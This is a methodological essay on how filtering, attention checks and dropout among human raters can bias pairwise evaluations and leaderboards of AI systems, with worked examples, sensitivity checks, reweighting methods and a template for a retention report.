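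With two groups, the covariance is the product of the groups' shares, the gap in their pass rates, and the gap in their preferences. Here that is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0216, and dividing by 0.48 gives the 4.5-point change.

If either gap is zero, the win rate doesn't change. Dividing by the average pass rate means the same gaps shift the win rate more when a filter removes more people. With pass rates of 90% and 60%, A would win 50.8%, still enough to reverse the order. With 95% and 85%, A would win 48.8% and B would stay ahead.

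Recruiting more raters doesn't correct the error. A study ten times as large would have a narrower interval around 52.5%, so readers would be more confident in the wrong winner.

### A smoke test that overlaps with the outcome

Ortiz and colleagues use a smoke test to ask raters whether pages appeared, and the raters' later answers to the same question determine which comparisons count. The filter therefore selects raters partly by how they answer one of the study's own questions.

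The removed raters had reported working apps more often than the remaining raters, so removing them lowered the share of comparisons in which both apps appeared from 61.3% to 53.9%. The base filters had not changed this share.

The removed raters said that a single app appeared in 80.8% of their answers, compared with 68.6% for the kept raters. If the removed raters had been clicking at random, their rate would have been about 50%, below that of the kept raters.

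Habitual yes-saying is a better explanation. If some of the removed raters said "yes" automatically and the rest answered like the kept raters, about 39% of the group's answers would have to be automatic. But a mixture of 50% automatic answers, 20% coin flips and 30% careful answers fits almost as well. These reports therefore can't show whether the smoke test reached its 59% break-even point, especially since someone who says "yes" by habit may still have a real preference between two apps.

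Another possible explanation is that the kept raters were stricter, answering "no" when an app loaded slowly or displayed badly. The removed raters may also have had faster connections or larger screens, so that more apps worked for them.

The researchers' automated audit helps to separate these explanations. It requested each app's page and, if the server responded normally, opened the page in a browser to look for crashes and visible elements. The table compares each group's reports with the share of apps that passed:

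| Service | Apps that passed the audit | Kept raters' reports minus audit | Removed raters' reports minus audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt | 64.6% | +2.0 points | +16.3 points |
| Replit | 75.0% | −4.8 | +5.2 |
| Firebase Studio | 84.4% | −15.3 | −2.9 |

Bolt provides the best evidence of yes-saying. If the audit was right about which Bolt apps failed, and raters saw each app about equally often, the removed raters must have answered "yes" in at least 46% of their views of failed apps, compared with at least 6% for the kept raters. Better screens wouldn't explain the difference, because they don't repair a page that returns an error. General strictness among the kept raters wouldn't explain it either, because it would have put their reports well below the audit for Bolt too.

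Replit is less informative because the removed and kept raters missed the audit's figure by about the same amount in opposite directions. This would happen if the removed raters said yes somewhat too readily and the kept raters were somewhat too strict.

For Firebase Studio, the removed raters' results were closer to the audit's than the kept raters' results were. Strictness or slow connections among the kept raters could explain much of their 15-point shortfall. The published results include no device information, so there is no way to tell which mattered more.

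Habitual yes-saying is probably the largest part of the explanation, even though the two groups differed little in overall accuracy. Averaged over the three services, the kept raters' reports were 7.4 points from the audit and the removed raters' were 8.1.

Ortiz and colleagues also compared the audit with participants' reports app by app. The two agreed on 254 of 288 apps (88%), compared with about 62% expected by chance. Of the 34 disagreements, 18 concerned Firebase Studio. The comparison apparently used filtered data, because the participants' average rates in it (65% to 68%) are close to those of the kept raters and well below those of the whole crowd (74% to 76%). The agreement therefore supports the kept raters' reports, but it doesn't show that the removed raters would have agreed with the audit less often.

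To pass the smoke test, raters also had to avoid giving negative ratings for clarity and ease, two scales they later used to score the generated apps. The test therefore selects for generous raters and may have raised the average scores, which ranged from 3.68 to 3.96 out of 5. It should have less effect on the differences between the three services, because generous raters would score all of them higher.

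The side-by-side question let all raters answer that both apps appeared, only A or only B, but not that neither did. Kept raters reported 31% of single apps missing, so if failures were independent, both apps would have been missing in about 10% of pairs. Any rater who saw such a pair and finished the page had to give a false answer, and those who chose "both" recorded a preference between two blank pages.

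The smoke test left the mix of opponents almost unchanged. Bolt against Firebase Studio made up 30% of the usable comparisons before the test and 29% after, and the shares of the other two pairs changed by about one percentage point or less. Any change the test caused in the win rates must therefore have come from how the removed raters judged the apps, or which apps they judged, rather than from how often each pair of services was compared.

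### Why larger effects don't prove that the data improved

Removing random answers increases the measured differences between systems, but removing sincere raters who disagree with the majority can too. An increase therefore doesn't show that a filter was sound, though analysts often cite it as justification.

An experiment in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) shows how hard it is to tell these apart. It compared images that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, produced from ordinary requests with images it produced from the same requests with the words shuffled. "Ball on a chair" might become "chair on a ball", so raters should prefer the image from the original request.

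The researchers recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them four sets of images. For each set, participants estimated the percentage chance that the normal system was better and, separately, the chance that the shuffled one was. The two estimates should add up to 100%, so the researchers excluded anyone whose total exceeded 110% for any set. They also excluded people who weren't native English speakers or had submitted more than once. The remaining 29 people had stronger preferences on average.

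The effects had to grow by about 44% to compensate for the smaller sample (√(60/29) = 1.44), assuming the answers were equally spread out before and after raters were removed. A more serious problem is that the consistency rule used the same answers that measured the preference.

The filter was also one-sided. It removed anyone who answered 70% and 50%, a total of 120%, but could keep someone who answered 50% and 30%, a total of 80%, though both totals were 20 points away from 100%. Removing only people with high totals lowers the average answer to each question. For the shuffled system, where a sensible answer is below 50%, a lower average looks like a stronger preference even if the remaining people were no more careful.

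The same rule would pull answers about the normal system down towards 50%, so it can't explain stronger preferences on both questions. The filter probably also removed some real confusion. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also report that the two answers were more consistent after filtering, but removing people for inconsistent answers will tend to produce that result.

Unlike most evaluations, their experiment had the advantage that everyone knew which system ought to win. The averages already favored that system before filtering, so a larger effect was at least a change in the expected direction. In a separate experiment with 90 people, on stories by language models of different sizes, the researchers found all five preferences they expected without using the consistency rule.

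When nobody knows the correct ranking, a larger effect after filtering could mean that the filter removed noise or minority tastes, or that the analyst tried several cutoffs and kept the one with the clearest result. Evidence that the filter worked has to come from something other than the raters' preferences, such as the audit of which apps loaded.

### Filters that act after raters have seen the outputs

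Many evaluations randomly assign outputs to raters. On average, the people who see one system's outputs then resemble those who see another's, so differences in their answers reflect the systems. A filter can make these groups differ if it removes raters based on behaviour that the outputs influence.

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) demonstrates the problem with an experiment on opinions of a judge. Participants first placed themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. They then read a short biography of Allison Eid, a Colorado judge. For a random half of participants, the biography also mentioned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Finally, participants rated how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office, on a four-point scale, and placed her on the liberal-conservative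 scale.

Among the 1,182 people who answered the voting question, the mention of Trump lowered support by 0.21 points. The researchers then split the sample by how close people had placed Eid to themselves:

| Participants | Effect of mentioning Trump |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.21 |
| Placed Eid within one point of themselves | +0.26 |
| Placed Eid further away | −0.46 |

The effect reversed in the first subgroup because the biography changed who belonged to it, and the comparison was no longer between similar people. People who read about Trump thought Eid was more conservative, so those who still felt close to her were more conservative themselves (4.6 on the scale, against 3.7 among those who hadn't read about him).

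Researchers evaluating AI systems would make the same mistake if one system's outputs made the task easier and they kept only the raters who said afterwards that the task was easy.

The practice is also common in political science. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental articles from 2012 to 2014 in three of the field's leading journals. In 35 of them, the researchers selected or adjusted their data using something the experiment could have affected, and in 19 of those 35, they dropped participants or analysed a subset.

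Showing that each system lost the same share of raters doesn't solve the problem. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove this with a small example, which the table below adapts to two equally good systems. Three kinds of people are equally common, and each person sees one system and then takes a check:

| Kind of person | Approves of either system? | Passes after seeing A? | Passes after seeing B? |
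|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased, distracted by A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard to please, distracted by B | No | Yes | No |
| Hard to please, never distracted | No | Yes | Yes |

A third of the raters fail in each case. But everyone who passes after seeing A is hard to please, so A's approval rate is 0%. Half of those who pass after seeing B are easily pleased, so B's approval rate is 50%.

Real data can look similar. Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment on public support for a nuclear strike, analysing responses from 2,730 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants read that nuclear weapons had a 90% chance of destroying a terrorist laboratory and that conventional weapons had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version. They then had to say how the two compared.

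The failure rates were 6.4% for the version in which the weapons were equally effective and 7.5% for the version with the widest gap. However, after weighting to match the original study's sample, women made up 25% of those who failed in the first version and 64% in the second.

Excluding these people also made an effect look weaker. Some who read that the chances were 90% and 70% called nuclear weapons "much" more effective, when the expected answer was "moderately". With them included, support for a nuclear strike was about as high at 70% as at 45%, which strengthened the original study's main conclusion.

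Both papers conclude that checks given before people see the experimental material can't make one system's raters differ systematically from another's. These checks may still change which population the results describe, as in the example with phone users.

By this standard, the smoke test in the app-builder study is sound, because every rater took it before seeing any of the competing apps. The base filters are more doubtful. A rater whose first few apps were broken had more reason to leave before 12.5 minutes and so fail the time floor. A blank app takes only seconds to judge, so a rater who saw many was more likely to reach the limit of 20 comparisons.

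Removing raters probably distorts the result only a little when each rater sees all the systems several times. The distortion is larger when raters see only one or two pairs, or when the filter removes individual comparisons. For instance, a minimum time per answer may discard comparisons that raters made quickly because one output was plainly worse. That would make the weaker system look better than it is.

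The same reasoning applies to a control task placed halfway through a session. It can detect raters who have stopped paying attention, but they may have stopped because one system's outputs were dull. An analyst can safely use such a task to describe the data, but should be more cautious about using it to exclude raters.

### When one system drives raters away

Raters who quit can bias a result in the same way, even if the researchers exclude no one. Suppose raters compare systems A and B 100 times, and each system would win 50 comparisons if every rater answered. In 20 of those comparisons, A freezes and the rater would have chosen B. If these 20 raters close the page instead of answering, A wins 50 of the remaining 80 comparisons, or 62.5%, because the comparisons in which it froze are missing from the data.

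The rule that both apps must appear has a similar effect, even when every rater answers. Coppock (2019) discusses a parallel case, in which researchers emailed election officials under names that suggested the sender was either Latino or non-Latino white. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, but the name had already influenced who replied, so the two sets of replies came from different kinds of officials.

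Leaving out apps that didn't load might help to explain why Firebase Studio ranked last for ease of use in the app-builder study when raters scored apps one at a time, but first when they compared apps side by side. Its single-app score was 3.68, against 3.81 for Bolt and 3.85 for Replit. Ortiz and colleagues plausibly conclude that direct comparison is the more sensitive method. But the two rankings also describe somewhat different sets of apps, because the single-app scores cover 2,953 viewings of apps that loaded, while the 1,071 side-by-side comparisons cover only 2,142.

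Dropout is often large enough to affect results. Zhou and Fishbach observed rates of 30% to 50% in standard psychology tasks online. To show how, they asked people to imagine applying either eyeliner or aftershave and then to give their weight. Pacific Standard reports that those who finished the eyeliner version weighed about 23 pounds less. Many people had quit on seeing the task, and women made up 43% of those who remained in the eyeliner group but 30% of those in the aftershave group.

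The difference in gender can explain only part of the false result. If men weigh 30 pounds more than women on average, a 13-point difference in the share of women accounts for only about 4 pounds. The rest must have come from other differences between the people who stayed, or from chance. If a researcher had recorded only gender, correcting for it would therefore have left most of the false result in place.

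Dropout can also leave one group with more careless people. *Data Replicada #6* (Joe and Leif, 2020) repeated a study in which some participants wrote about times when resources were scarce and others about things they had done that week. All then judged the quality of ten computer monitors from their prices. As in the original study, people who had written about scarcity relied less on price.

However, many more people had quit the scarcity task, which was harder to do honestly. Joe read every written answer and found that 23.4% of those remaining in the scarcity group had ignored the instructions, compared with 11.1% in the other group. Their quality ratings were only weakly related to price, which was enough to produce the difference. The effect disappeared among participants who had followed the instructions.

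The participants who answered carelessly also tended to choose the high end of the scale on other questions, so their answers didn't simply cancel out. In an AI evaluation where each rater scores one system, careful raters could drop out if the system's outputs are tiring to read, while careless raters stay and raise its score.

The evidence has some limits. Joe knew which group each answer came from, though not how the person had judged the monitors. The original researchers replied that, in their own data, poor answers were equally common in both groups. Joe and Leif called the replication inconclusive.

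Asking for commitment at the start can reduce dropout. Zhou and Fishbach halved it by telling people how much quitting harms a study and having them type a promise to answer open-ended questions. But dropout can fall overall and still differ between groups. In a follow-up with 2,101 people, Joe and Leif warned half of them about a tedious vowel-counting task and made them complete it before the writing task. Far fewer of them quit later, but many more people still quit the scarcity task than the other one.

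Researchers running a pairwise study should record which outputs were on the screen when each rater left. If raters leave much more often during one system's outputs than during another's, the missing comparisons would probably have counted against that system.

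## Testing whether the result depends on the filters

An analyst can check whether the result depends on a filter, even though nobody can prove that the filter removed exactly the careless raters. If the same system comes first under every reasonable rule, readers who disagree with the published rule have little reason to doubt the winner. The checks below are in rough order of effort, from one that needs only the original file and an hour or two to one that needs a statistical model and many answers from each rater.

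### Rerunning the ranking

The analyst calculates win rates and Bradley-Terry scores for all raters, repeats the calculation after each filter, and reports the results side by side. Ortiz and colleagues give the number of usable comparisons at every stage of their app-builder study but report win rates only for the final stage, so readers can't tell whether Firebase Studio also led among all 828 raters.

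The next step is to move each threshold in both directions. For the app-builder study, a reasonable set might be:

| Filter | Looser | As published | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | 10 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Limit on comparisons | None | Fewer than 20 | Fewer than 15 |
| Smoke test | Only the three answers about which pages appeared | All five answers | All five, with clarity and ease rated above the midpoint |

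These options make 27 combinations, which software can run in minutes. A good summary includes the number of combinations in which each system ranks first, along with each system's lowest and highest win rate. Agreement among the 27 rankings is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they share many of the same raters.

Even a filter that removed raters at random would move the win rates a little. Because the kept raters are part of the whole sample, the variance of that random movement is the difference between two variances:

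$$\text{Var}(p_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{all}}) = \text{Var}(p_{\text{kept}}) - \text{Var}(p_{\text{all}})$$

Firebase Studio had 1,706 usable comparisons before filtering and 670 after. If comparisons were independent, removing that many at random would change a win rate of 42.5% by less than about 2.9 points 19 times out of 20. A larger change would suggest that the removed raters had answered differently from the rest, whether from carelessness or different preferences. An analyst with the original file can instead remove the same number of raters at random 1,000 times and record how far the win rate moves each time. Removing whole raters also accounts for the similarity among one person's answers.

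Leotta and colleagues checked what consensus-based screening, which they had decided not to use, would have done to their comparisons of AI-generated videos:

1. They took the 120 raters who had finished at least 28 of the 35 pairs.
2. They coded each answer as +1 for video A, −1 for video B and 0 for "Equal", and averaged the answers to each question about each pair.
3. They correlated each rater's answers with those averages.
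4. They dropped the 30 raters with the lowest correlations and recalculated the results.

The win rate of their own collection, SynthForensics, rose by 1.1 points on both quality (from 71.5% to 72.6%) and realism (from 76.5% to 77.6%). Dropping raters who disagree with the majority nearly always moves a win rate towards the majority's choice, so only the size of the change is informative. Dropping 30 raters at random could easily have changed these figures as much. In 95% of random drops, the change would be no more than about 1.6 points on quality and 1.4 on realism.

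The published figures also give a rough idea of how the dropped raters had voted. A rise of 1.1 points after losing a quarter of the raters implies a gap of about 4.4 points between those kept and those dropped, so the dropped raters must have preferred SynthForensics on quality about 68% of the time. Someone choosing at random among three buttons would have done so 33% of the time. Most of the 30 therefore seem to have answered in earnest, and as a group they picked the same winner. (The estimate is rough because the 71.5% leaves out two raters who had pressed one button throughout.)

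This test covers only one filter. It included only raters who had already met the completion rule, which accounted for 39 of the 41 raters the study removed. Adding back those 39 raters' partial answers would be just as easy and probably more revealing.

### How few removals could change the winner

Rerunning the analysis with different filter rules tests only the rules that the analyst thought of. A stricter check is to search for the smallest set of comparisons whose removal would put a different system first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* describes a fast way to do this and applies it to several public leaderboards.

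Trying every possible set is out of the question. There are about 1.65 billion ways to drop just two votes from the 57,477 in the paper's Chatbot Arena data. The method uses a shortcut instead:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and note the gap between the top two scores.
2. Give every vote a weight of 1, so that a weight of 0 would mean dropping it.
3. For each vote, calculate how fast the gap would change if the weight fell slightly. This rate is the vote's influence.
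4. Select the votes whose removal should shrink the gap most, up to a chosen limit such as 1% of the total.
5. Refit the model without them and see whether the order really changes.

The fourth step relies on an approximation. If *S* is the set of dropped votes and *wₙ* is the weight of vote *n*, then:

$$\text{gap without } S \;\approx\; \text{gap} - \sum_{n \in S} \frac{\partial\,\text{gap}}{\partial w_n}$$

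This assumes that halving a vote's weight has half the effect of dropping it, and that the effects of several votes add up. Because this is only roughly true, the last step, the refit, is needed to confirm that a reversal is real. The search can still miss a set of votes that would reverse the ranking if dropped, so finding none doesn't prove that no such set exists.

To test whether a different system could enter the top five, the method compares systems in the top five with systems outside it, starting with the pairs whose scores are closest. On a dataset of about 50,000 votes, testing the top place and the top five took less than three minutes on a laptop.

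In the Chatbot Arena data, dropping two votes changed which model ranked first. Both votes recorded losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these have the most influence on the ranking because a strong model should almost never lose such a match. Without those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

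| Human votes or results | Removals that changed the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (chatbots with web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (fixed questions) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

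The basketball result is a useful comparison because scores don't depend on anyone's attention or taste. Needing only a tiny number of removals mostly means that the top two are very close. MT-bench required far more removals, which the researchers attribute to its expert annotators and its 80 carefully designed questions. It also covers only six models, so the gaps between them may have been larger.

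All these figures are worst cases, because the search chooses votes for their effect on the result, whereas an ordinary filter removes raters who rushed or failed a check. No sensible filter would remove just those two votes from Chatbot Arena. But a tiny number is still a warning, since a filter that removed a random half of the votes could easily swap the ranks of two models this close.

The app-builder study looks more robust by this measure. Its published totals allow a similar calculation using win rates instead of scores. Removing Firebase Studio's wins over Bolt closes the gap between them fastest, because each removal lowers Firebase Studio's win rate and raises Bolt's. Putting Bolt first on ease of use would require removing 75 of these wins, or 7% of the 1,071 comparisons. Second place is less secure, since removing 42 of Bolt's wins over Replit (4%) would move Replit into second.

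Since filters usually remove whole raters, an analyst can add up the influence of each rater's votes and drop the most influential raters instead of individual votes. The 205 raters in the app-builder study compared Firebase Studio with Bolt an average of 1.5 times each, so removing 75 wins from that comparison would probably require removing several dozen raters who all favored the same tool.

This check removes more of the kept data, so it can't show how the answers already discarded would have affected the ranking.

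### Bounds on the discarded answers

Even when a study doesn't publish the discarded answers, a reader can calculate the most extreme results that including them could have produced. Firebase Studio won about 285 of its 670 kept comparisons on ease of use. Filtering discarded another 1,036 in which both apps had appeared. Over all 1,706 comparisons, Firebase Studio's win rate would be 17% (285 ÷ 1,706) if it lost or tied every discarded one, and 77% (1,321 ÷ 1,706) if it won them all.

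In general, if a study keeps a share *r* of a system's comparisons and the system wins a share *p* of those, its overall win rate must lie in this range:

$$rp \;\le\; p_{\text{all}} \;\le\; rp + (1-r)$$

The width of the range is 1 − *r*, the share discarded, so recruiting more raters doesn't narrow it. Here are the ranges for all three services:

| System | Kept comparisons | Before filtering | Win rate, kept raters | Possible win rate, all raters |
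|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firebase Studio | 670 | 1,706 | 42.5% | 17%–77% |
| Bolt | 710 | 1,822 | 31.7% | 12%–73% |
| Replit | 762 | 1,878 | 26.0% | 11%–70% |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so without any assumptions about the discarded answers, the study can't establish which service all the raters preferred. That is a severe standard, and few heavily filtered studies would meet it. The ranges are most useful as a starting point, because a reader can then add assumptions one at a time and see how much each contributes:

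| Assumption about the 1,036 discarded comparisons | Firebase Studio's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17%–77% |
| A third were ties, as among the kept comparisons | 17%–57% |
| Only 40% came from careful raters, and only those should count | 26%–64% |
| The removed raters' win rate was within 10 points of the kept raters' | 36%–49% |
| All were random clicks on the five-point scale | 41% |

The third row covers the preferences of all careful raters, including those the filters removed by mistake, so it answers a slightly different question from the other rows. This is a more sensible target because including random clicks in a win rate serves no purpose. The range is still wide if the wrongly removed raters could have preferred anything.

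A reader can also calculate how much the removed raters' preferences would have to differ from the kept raters' to change the ranking. Over all the usable comparisons, Bolt would overtake Firebase Studio only if the removed raters favoured Bolt by about 7 points in win rate. The kept raters favoured Firebase Studio by nearly 11 points. A reversal that large is possible but would need a reason, such as a filter that removed most of the phone users. Replit would overtake Bolt if the removed raters favoured Replit by only about 4 points.

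These figures leave out sampling error, which would widen the ranges a little. They also cover only people who finished a comparison in which both apps appeared. Ortiz and colleagues collected the filtered answers, so they could replace all the ranges for those answers with actual win rates. For raters who quit before answering, no one can calculate more than a range without making assumptions.

### Weighting the raters who remain

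Another approach, called inverse-probability weighting, keeps the filter but gives more weight to the remaining raters who were less likely to pass it. If one group of raters had a 30% chance of passing, each member who passed counts as about 3.3 of those who started (1 ÷ 0.3).

The earlier example of an attention check that displayed badly on phones shows how it works. Imagine 1,000 careful raters, of whom 60% of the computer users and 30% of the phone users pass:

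| | Computer users | Phone users |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who started | 600 | 400 |
| Raters who passed | 360 | 120 |
| Weight (1 ÷ chance of passing) | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Passing raters × weight | 600 | 400 |
| How often they choose system A | 60% | 30% |

Without weights, A wins 52.5% of comparisons and appears to lead. Weighting lowers its win rate to (600 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.3) ÷ 1,000, or 48%, which matches the rate among all 1,000 raters.

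The correction costs some precision, because a few people now have more influence. The equivalent number of equally weighted raters is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

Here the 480 remaining raters are equivalent to about 429. The loss can be much worse if some groups rarely pass. A rater from a group with a 2% pass rate would get a weight of 50, so one unusual rater could change the overall result. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate more stable. If nobody from a group passed, weighting cannot recover that group's preferences.

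To account for more than one or two characteristics, the analyst usually uses a regression to predict each rater's chance of passing from age, device, language and whatever else the study recorded before the filter. This requires background data on the people who failed as well as those who passed. Ortiz and colleagues can't use this method because they can no longer match background answers to raters.

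Leotta and colleagues published enough data to reweight their result by age. Their filters kept 71% of raters aged 18 to 25, 79% of those aged 26 to 35 and 70% of those aged 36 to 50. Weighting each age group back to its original size changes SynthForensics' win rate on quality only from 71.5% to 71.4%, because the filters removed similar shares of each group.

Weighting can't correct for differences that the study didn't measure. It assumes that, within each group, the people who passed and those who failed have the same preferences. Suppose instead that the phone users who passed were unusually patient and chose A 40% of the time, while those who failed would have chosen it only 26% of the time. All the phone users together still choose A 30% of the time, so the correct win rate is still 48%. The unweighted win rate would be 55%, and weighting by device would lower it only to 52%, which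 removes less than half of the error and still gives the wrong winner.

### Matching a known population

Inverse-probability weights make the kept raters resemble the people who started the study, while post-stratification makes them resemble an outside population, such as a country's adults. To post-stratify, the analyst estimates preferences within each group, then averages the estimates, weighting each group by its share of that population. This requires no data on the removed raters.

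Petrova and colleagues used this method for the HUMAINE chatbot leaderboard. They had deliberately recruited groups of similar size, which gives good estimates for small groups but also makes those groups too prominent in a simple average. Their model gives each chatbot a baseline skill *θ* plus an adjustment *u* for every age, ethnic and political group. A positive adjustment means that the group likes the chatbot more than people in general do. The population score then weights each adjustment by *w*, the group's share of the population:

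$$\theta^{\text{pop}} = \theta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum_{\text{age}} w\,u + \sum_{\text{ethnicity}} w\,u + \sum_{\text{politics}} w\,u\right)$$

The factor of 1/√3 keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one. The model also pulls the groups' adjustments towards zero unless the data support large differences, so a few odd answers from one group don't distort the leaderboard.

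Adding the adjustments together means the researchers need to know only how many people are over 55 and how many are Democrats, not how many are both. (Petrova and colleagues refer to census data for these shares, but neither the American nor the British census asks about party support, so the political shares presumably come from elsewhere.) The drawback is that the model can't represent a chatbot that appeals to older Democrats in particular but not to older people or Democrats in general.

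Post-stratification corrects only for the characteristics in the formula. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that gender, education and socioeconomic status could matter too. Post-stratification also can't make panel members typical of the public. People over 55 who take paid studies on Prolific may be more comfortable with chatbots than others their age, and giving them more weight doesn't correct for that difference.

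Small groups also make weighting difficult. Only two of the 118 raters in Leotta and colleagues' final sample were over 50, so weighting that sample to match a whole country would make two people represent a large share of its adults. Comparing win rates within each age group is simpler and more convincing here. In the three younger groups, SynthForensics' win rate on quality ranged from 59% (ages 36 to 50) to 76% (ages 18 to 25), so it would win more than half of the comparisons under any mix of those groups. When every large group prefers the same system, the analyst hardly needs weights to defend the winner, though they may still matter for the size of its lead.

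### Estimating each rater's reliability

The remaining option excludes nobody and estimates how much to trust each person. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, extend the Bradley-Terry model in this way and call the result BBQ. Each rater *r* has a reliability *q* between 0 and 1. With probability *q* the rater makes an informed choice, and otherwise flips a coin:

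$$P(r \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \tfrac{1}{2} + q_r\left(p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here *pᵢⱼ* is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that system *i* beats system *j*, which depends on the two systems' strengths. The software doesn't know the strengths or the reliabilities in advance, so it improves its estimates of both in turn:

1. Start with a guess for every strength and every reliability.
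2. For each answer, calculate the probability that it was informed, given the current guesses.
3. Set each rater's reliability to the average of these probabilities, pulled towards a typical value.
4. Recalculate the strengths, counting each win in proportion to the probability that it was informed.
5. Repeat until the scores stop changing.

Suppose a rater's current reliability is 0.8 and system A is expected to beat system B 80% of the time. If the rater picks A, the probability that the choice was informed is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.10), or 86%. If the rater picks B, it is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.10), or 62%. Every vote against the favourite therefore lowers the rater's estimated reliability.

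Aczel and colleagues tested the model on eight datasets. The most informative came from 112 people who looked at an original image and chose which of two others resembled it more. Fifty had passed tests of colour vision and of sensitivity to faint shapes, and had practised on training pairs. The other 62 had not been through this screening. The original was also among the images being compared, so the researchers knew which image should win.

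With the unscreened raters alone, BBQ correctly put the original first, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and an older reliability model did not. With the screened raters or with everyone, all three models got it right. The researchers then resampled whole raters 10,000 times and counted how often the winner stayed the same:

| Raters | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Older reliability model | BBQ |
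|---|---|---|---|
| 50 screened | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| 62 unscreened | 24.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |
| All 112 | 75.1% | 85.3% | 99.3% |

For the ordinary model, discarding more than half of the raters made the winner much more stable (98.9% against 75.1%), so screening was worth the lost data. BBQ produced a winner about as stable with all the raters included. But that stability depended on the screened raters, since BBQ's winner was far less stable with the unscreened group alone. A reliability model estimates how reliable raters are by comparing them with the emerging consensus, which provides little information if too few raters are careful.

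The benefit was mostly limited to first place. For all 112 raters, the average correlation between the resampled rankings and the full one was 0.927 with BBQ and 0.924 with the ordinary model. On the HUMAINE data, whose raters came from a screened panel, the winner stayed the same in 97.5% of resamples with BBQ and 97.3% without it. Theis works for Mabyduck, the company whose platform collected the image ratings, but others can easily test the method.

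The model also needs many answers from each person. The 112 raters gave about 36 each, whereas those in the app-builder study gave about five usable ones. With the researchers' settings, someone who made five choices, each for an underdog with a 20% chance of winning, would still get a reliability of 0.81, against 0.92 for someone who always chose the favourite. After 40 such answers, the figures would be 0.29 and 0.96. In the app-builder study, the model would give careless and careful raters similar reliabilities.

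The model's most serious weakness is that it can give careful raters low reliability estimates because they disagree with the others. Aczel and colleagues found that raters with higher estimated reliability agreed more with the final ranking (a correlation of 0.55 among the screened raters and 0.72 among the unscreened) and took this as validation. But the model estimates reliability from agreement, so a correlation is almost guaranteed. Some unscreened raters agreed with the ranking less than half the time. Which image looks more like the original is a fairly objective question, so these raters may have misunderstood it, or the result may be chance. In a study of taste, the same pattern could come from people with a consistent minority preference.

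In an extreme case, 100 careful raters might each compare systems A and B on 40 prompts, with seventy always preferring A and thirty always preferring B. With the researchers' settings, the model would estimate that the thirty were mostly guessing and that A had a more than 99% chance of winning an informed comparison, though only 70% of the raters prefer it. The minority would have almost no influence on the result, even though nobody had been excluded.

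Ambiguous items can also make careful people look unreliable. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers classify texts from 14 political science studies. When the students disagreed about a text, the models and the crowd workers also disagreed more. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement. The crowd workers still agreed with the students much less than the models did, so the texts don't explain all of their disagreement. BBQ accounts for how close two systems are overall, but not for how close they are on a particular prompt, so a rater who saw many prompts where they were close would get an unfairly low score.

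An analyst who uses a reliability model should therefore compare its estimates with evidence that doesn't depend on preferences, such as smoke tests, repeated pairs and response times. If low-scoring raters also fail those checks, they were probably careless. If they pass, and particularly if they agree with one another, they are more likely to be a minority with different tastes. The analyst should then report their ranking separately instead of giving their ratings less weight.

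## Writing and judging a retention report

A retention report shows who judged the systems, who quit or failed a filter, and whether removing people changed the result. It needs one table with a row for every stage between recruitment and the final ranking, and another comparing the raters kept with those removed. Both tables can go in an appendix, but the starting and final totals and the exclusion rules belong in the main text because many readers don't read the appendix.

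### The table of stages

Each row should state the exclusion rule precisely enough that someone else with the raw data could remove the same people. For example, "less than 12.5 minutes in the survey" is precise enough, but "low-quality responses" is too vague. The row should also give the date the researchers set the rule, because a threshold deserves less trust if they chose it after seeing which system was winning.

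The next columns give the number of raters and comparisons left, each also as a share of the original total and of the previous stage. Comparisons per rater need a median as well as a mean, because a few heavy raters can pull the mean well above the number most raters completed. Counts for each pair of systems show whether a filter removed a larger share of comparisons from some pairs than from others. The last column gives the main result, recalculated at every stage.

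All of this is too wide for one page, so the version below has two parts. It covers the app-builder study, but only what Ortiz and colleagues report in their paper.

| Stage | Exact rule | When the researchers fixed it | Raters left | Share of original | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the survey | – | – | *Not reported* | – | – |
| Everyone in the published count | Answered every question in a comparison | *Not reported* | 828 | 100% | *Not reported* |
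| Base filters | At least 12.5 minutes and fewer than 20 comparisons | After observing raters' behaviour; date *not reported* | 404 | 49% | 49% |
| Smoke test | Five expected answers in the first task | Task in place from the start; date of pass rule *not reported* | 205 | 25% | 51% |
| Both apps appeared | Rater said that both were on screen | *Not reported* | *Not reported* (at most 205) | At most 25% | *Not reported* |

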